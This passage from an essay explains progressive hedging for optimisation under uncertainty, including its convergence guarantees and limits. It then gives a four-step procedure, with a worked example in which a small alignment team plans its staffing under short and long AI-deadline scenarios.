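| 2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 35 | 56.7 | 11 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 32.8 | 53.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 50.9 | Less than 0.1 |

The first round alone removes four-fifths of the blending loss. The average dips to 31.7 in the fifth round and then settles at 32, with a subsidy and charge of 48. (Rockafellar and Wets suggest starting with prices of zero. This also works but is slower here, with averages of 50, 45, 40 and 36.4.)

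The two plans agree after the first round, at 40 people, but that is still eight too many, so a planner who stopped as soon as the scenarios agreed would stop too early. *Progressive Hedging*, a tutorial for the optimisation package JuMP, stops only when every scenario's plan is close to the average and the average has almost stopped moving. Under that rule the planner would continue, because the average had just moved by ten.

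The prices provide information about stakes that the original plans lack. When the planner offers the same subsidy or charge per person under both deadlines, the plan for the long deadline changes four times as much as the plan for the short one, because its curvature is a quarter as large. An organisation could apply this idea without a computer by asking colleagues how many people they would want under each deadline, and how much that number would change if each person cost somewhat more or less. If the number hardly changes, the curvature is high, and the final plan should stay closer to that scenario's target.

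### What convexity guarantees

Progressive hedging is certain to reach a best plan if one exists, the losses are convex (the counterpart of concave payoffs), and the constraints allow any average of two permitted plans. *Solving Stochastic Programming Problems with Risk Measures by Progressive Hedging* (Rockafellar, 2017) states this guarantee for any starting plan and for starting prices that average zero. A combined measure of how far the plan and prices are from their final values falls throughout, but the plan alone can briefly get worse while the prices are still improving, as in the fifth round of the example.

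Progressive hedging can also reach plans that aren't weighted averages of the original scenario plans, because its penalties for departing from the average change those plans. In the version of Wallace's building example where the product's price is either 0 or 9, and the firm can put up any fraction of the building, the blend is half of an equipped building. Progressive hedging finds the best policy, a whole building with no equipment, but only if the model includes the option to buy equipment later.

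The guarantee doesn't cover how long this will take. JuMP's tutorial takes more than 200 rounds to choose a production level for ten possible levels of demand, although it starts from zero rather than from the blend. The size of the penalty also matters. With r = 10 instead of 2, and starting prices set in the same way, the staffing average is still about 41 after two rounds. According to JuMP's tutorial, how best to adjust the penalty between rounds is an open question.

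Without convexity, the method may never settle on a plan. Rockafellar and Wets could show only that the result meets the basic conditions for a best plan if the method settles, which they called a big assumption, and if each step finds a plan that no nearby plan improves on. The result may still be much worse than a very different plan.

In the example where two projects each need seven of a team's ten people, blending at even odds puts five people on each project, and neither succeeds. Running more rounds doesn't help. The two scenarios are mirror images, so whenever the price shifts people towards the first project in one scenario's plan, it shifts the same number towards the second in the other's, and the average stays at five and five. Putting all ten people on either project would be much better.

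Progressive hedging is most useful when each scenario needs its own large model and solving them all together is too hard. Few alignment organisations are in that position. In the staffing example, the formula for the best plan gives 32 people directly, and a team choosing among a few projects can compare them in a table.

### A procedure for a small team

A small team can get most of the benefit of optimisation in four steps:

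1. List only the decisions that it has to make now. Leave out anything it can decide later without much loss.
2. Write down the best plan for each scenario and the blend, then add flexible options that none of these plans contains. It helps to ask what the team would do if it knew it would learn something important next year.
3. Score every candidate in every scenario, assuming that the team revises it sensibly later using only what it would know by then. Multiply the scores by the probabilities and add them up.
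4. Choose the candidate with the highest total, and set dates for reviewing it.

Suppose a team of six thinks the deadline is either two or eight years away. Quick work is worth 2 units per person per year if the deadline is short and nothing if it is long. The team could also develop theory A or theory B. If the deadline is long, one of the theories will turn out to be useful, and work on it is worth 1 unit per person per year. Work on the other is worth nothing. The team gives equal probability to three scenarios: a short deadline, a long deadline with theory A useful, and a long deadline with theory B useful.

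The team only has to decide now what its six members will do for the next two years. Each scenario plan puts all six on one kind of work, so the blend puts two people on quick work and two on each theory. None of the scenario plans includes finding out which theory is useful, because each assumes that the team already knows. One person can find out by comparing the theories, which takes two years and produces nothing else of value.

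In every row of the table, the team revises its plan after two years if the deadline hasn't come. If the team has already made the comparison, everyone moves to the useful theory. Otherwise, one person starts the comparison, while the other five split their time equally between the theories until that person has the answer two years later.

| First two years | Short deadline | Long, A useful | Long, B useful | Expected value |
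|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six on quick work | 24 | 29 | 29 | 27.3 |
| All six on theory A | 0 | 41 | 29 | 23.3 |
| Blend | 8 | 33 | 33 | 24.7 |
| One comparing, five on the theories | 0 | 41 | 41 | 27.3 |
| One comparing, five on quick work | 20 | 36 | 36 | 30.7 |

(Starting with theory B is worth the same as starting with theory A.)

The best candidate has one person compare the theories while the other five do quick work. If the deadline is short, this plan is worth 4 units less than putting everyone on quick work. If it is long, the team gains 7 units by having the answer two years earlier. The blend is worth 6 units less than the best candidate because it neither makes the comparison early nor puts many people on quick work.

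The scores have to account for later revisions. If the team assumed that it would never change its first assignment, the best candidate would be worth 20 units under the short deadline and nothing under the long one, for a weighted average of 6.7. It would then rank last, and the blend would be worth 13.3.

The team can then check whether its guesses matter. If the two theories remain equally likely to be useful, the best candidate stays the best for any chance of the short deadline between 20% and 64%. It also stays the best as long as the comparison has more than about a 17% chance of giving an answer. The team therefore doesn't need a precise forecast or a reliable comparison. It would do better to check whether one person can make the comparison in two years, and whether two people could do it in one.

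The table also shows that the team would average (24 + 48 + 48)/3 = 40 units with perfect foresight, so an overlooked option could add at most 9.3 units under the same assumptions. That potential gain justifies another hour of looking for options, but not months of refining the table.

Finally, the team sets its review dates. After six months, it could check whether the comparison is on schedule and whether the chance of the short deadline is still between 20% and 64%. It should also recalculate that range then, because a quarter of the comparison will be done and stopping would waste that work. The next major review comes at two years, when the comparison is due and the team can choose a theory.
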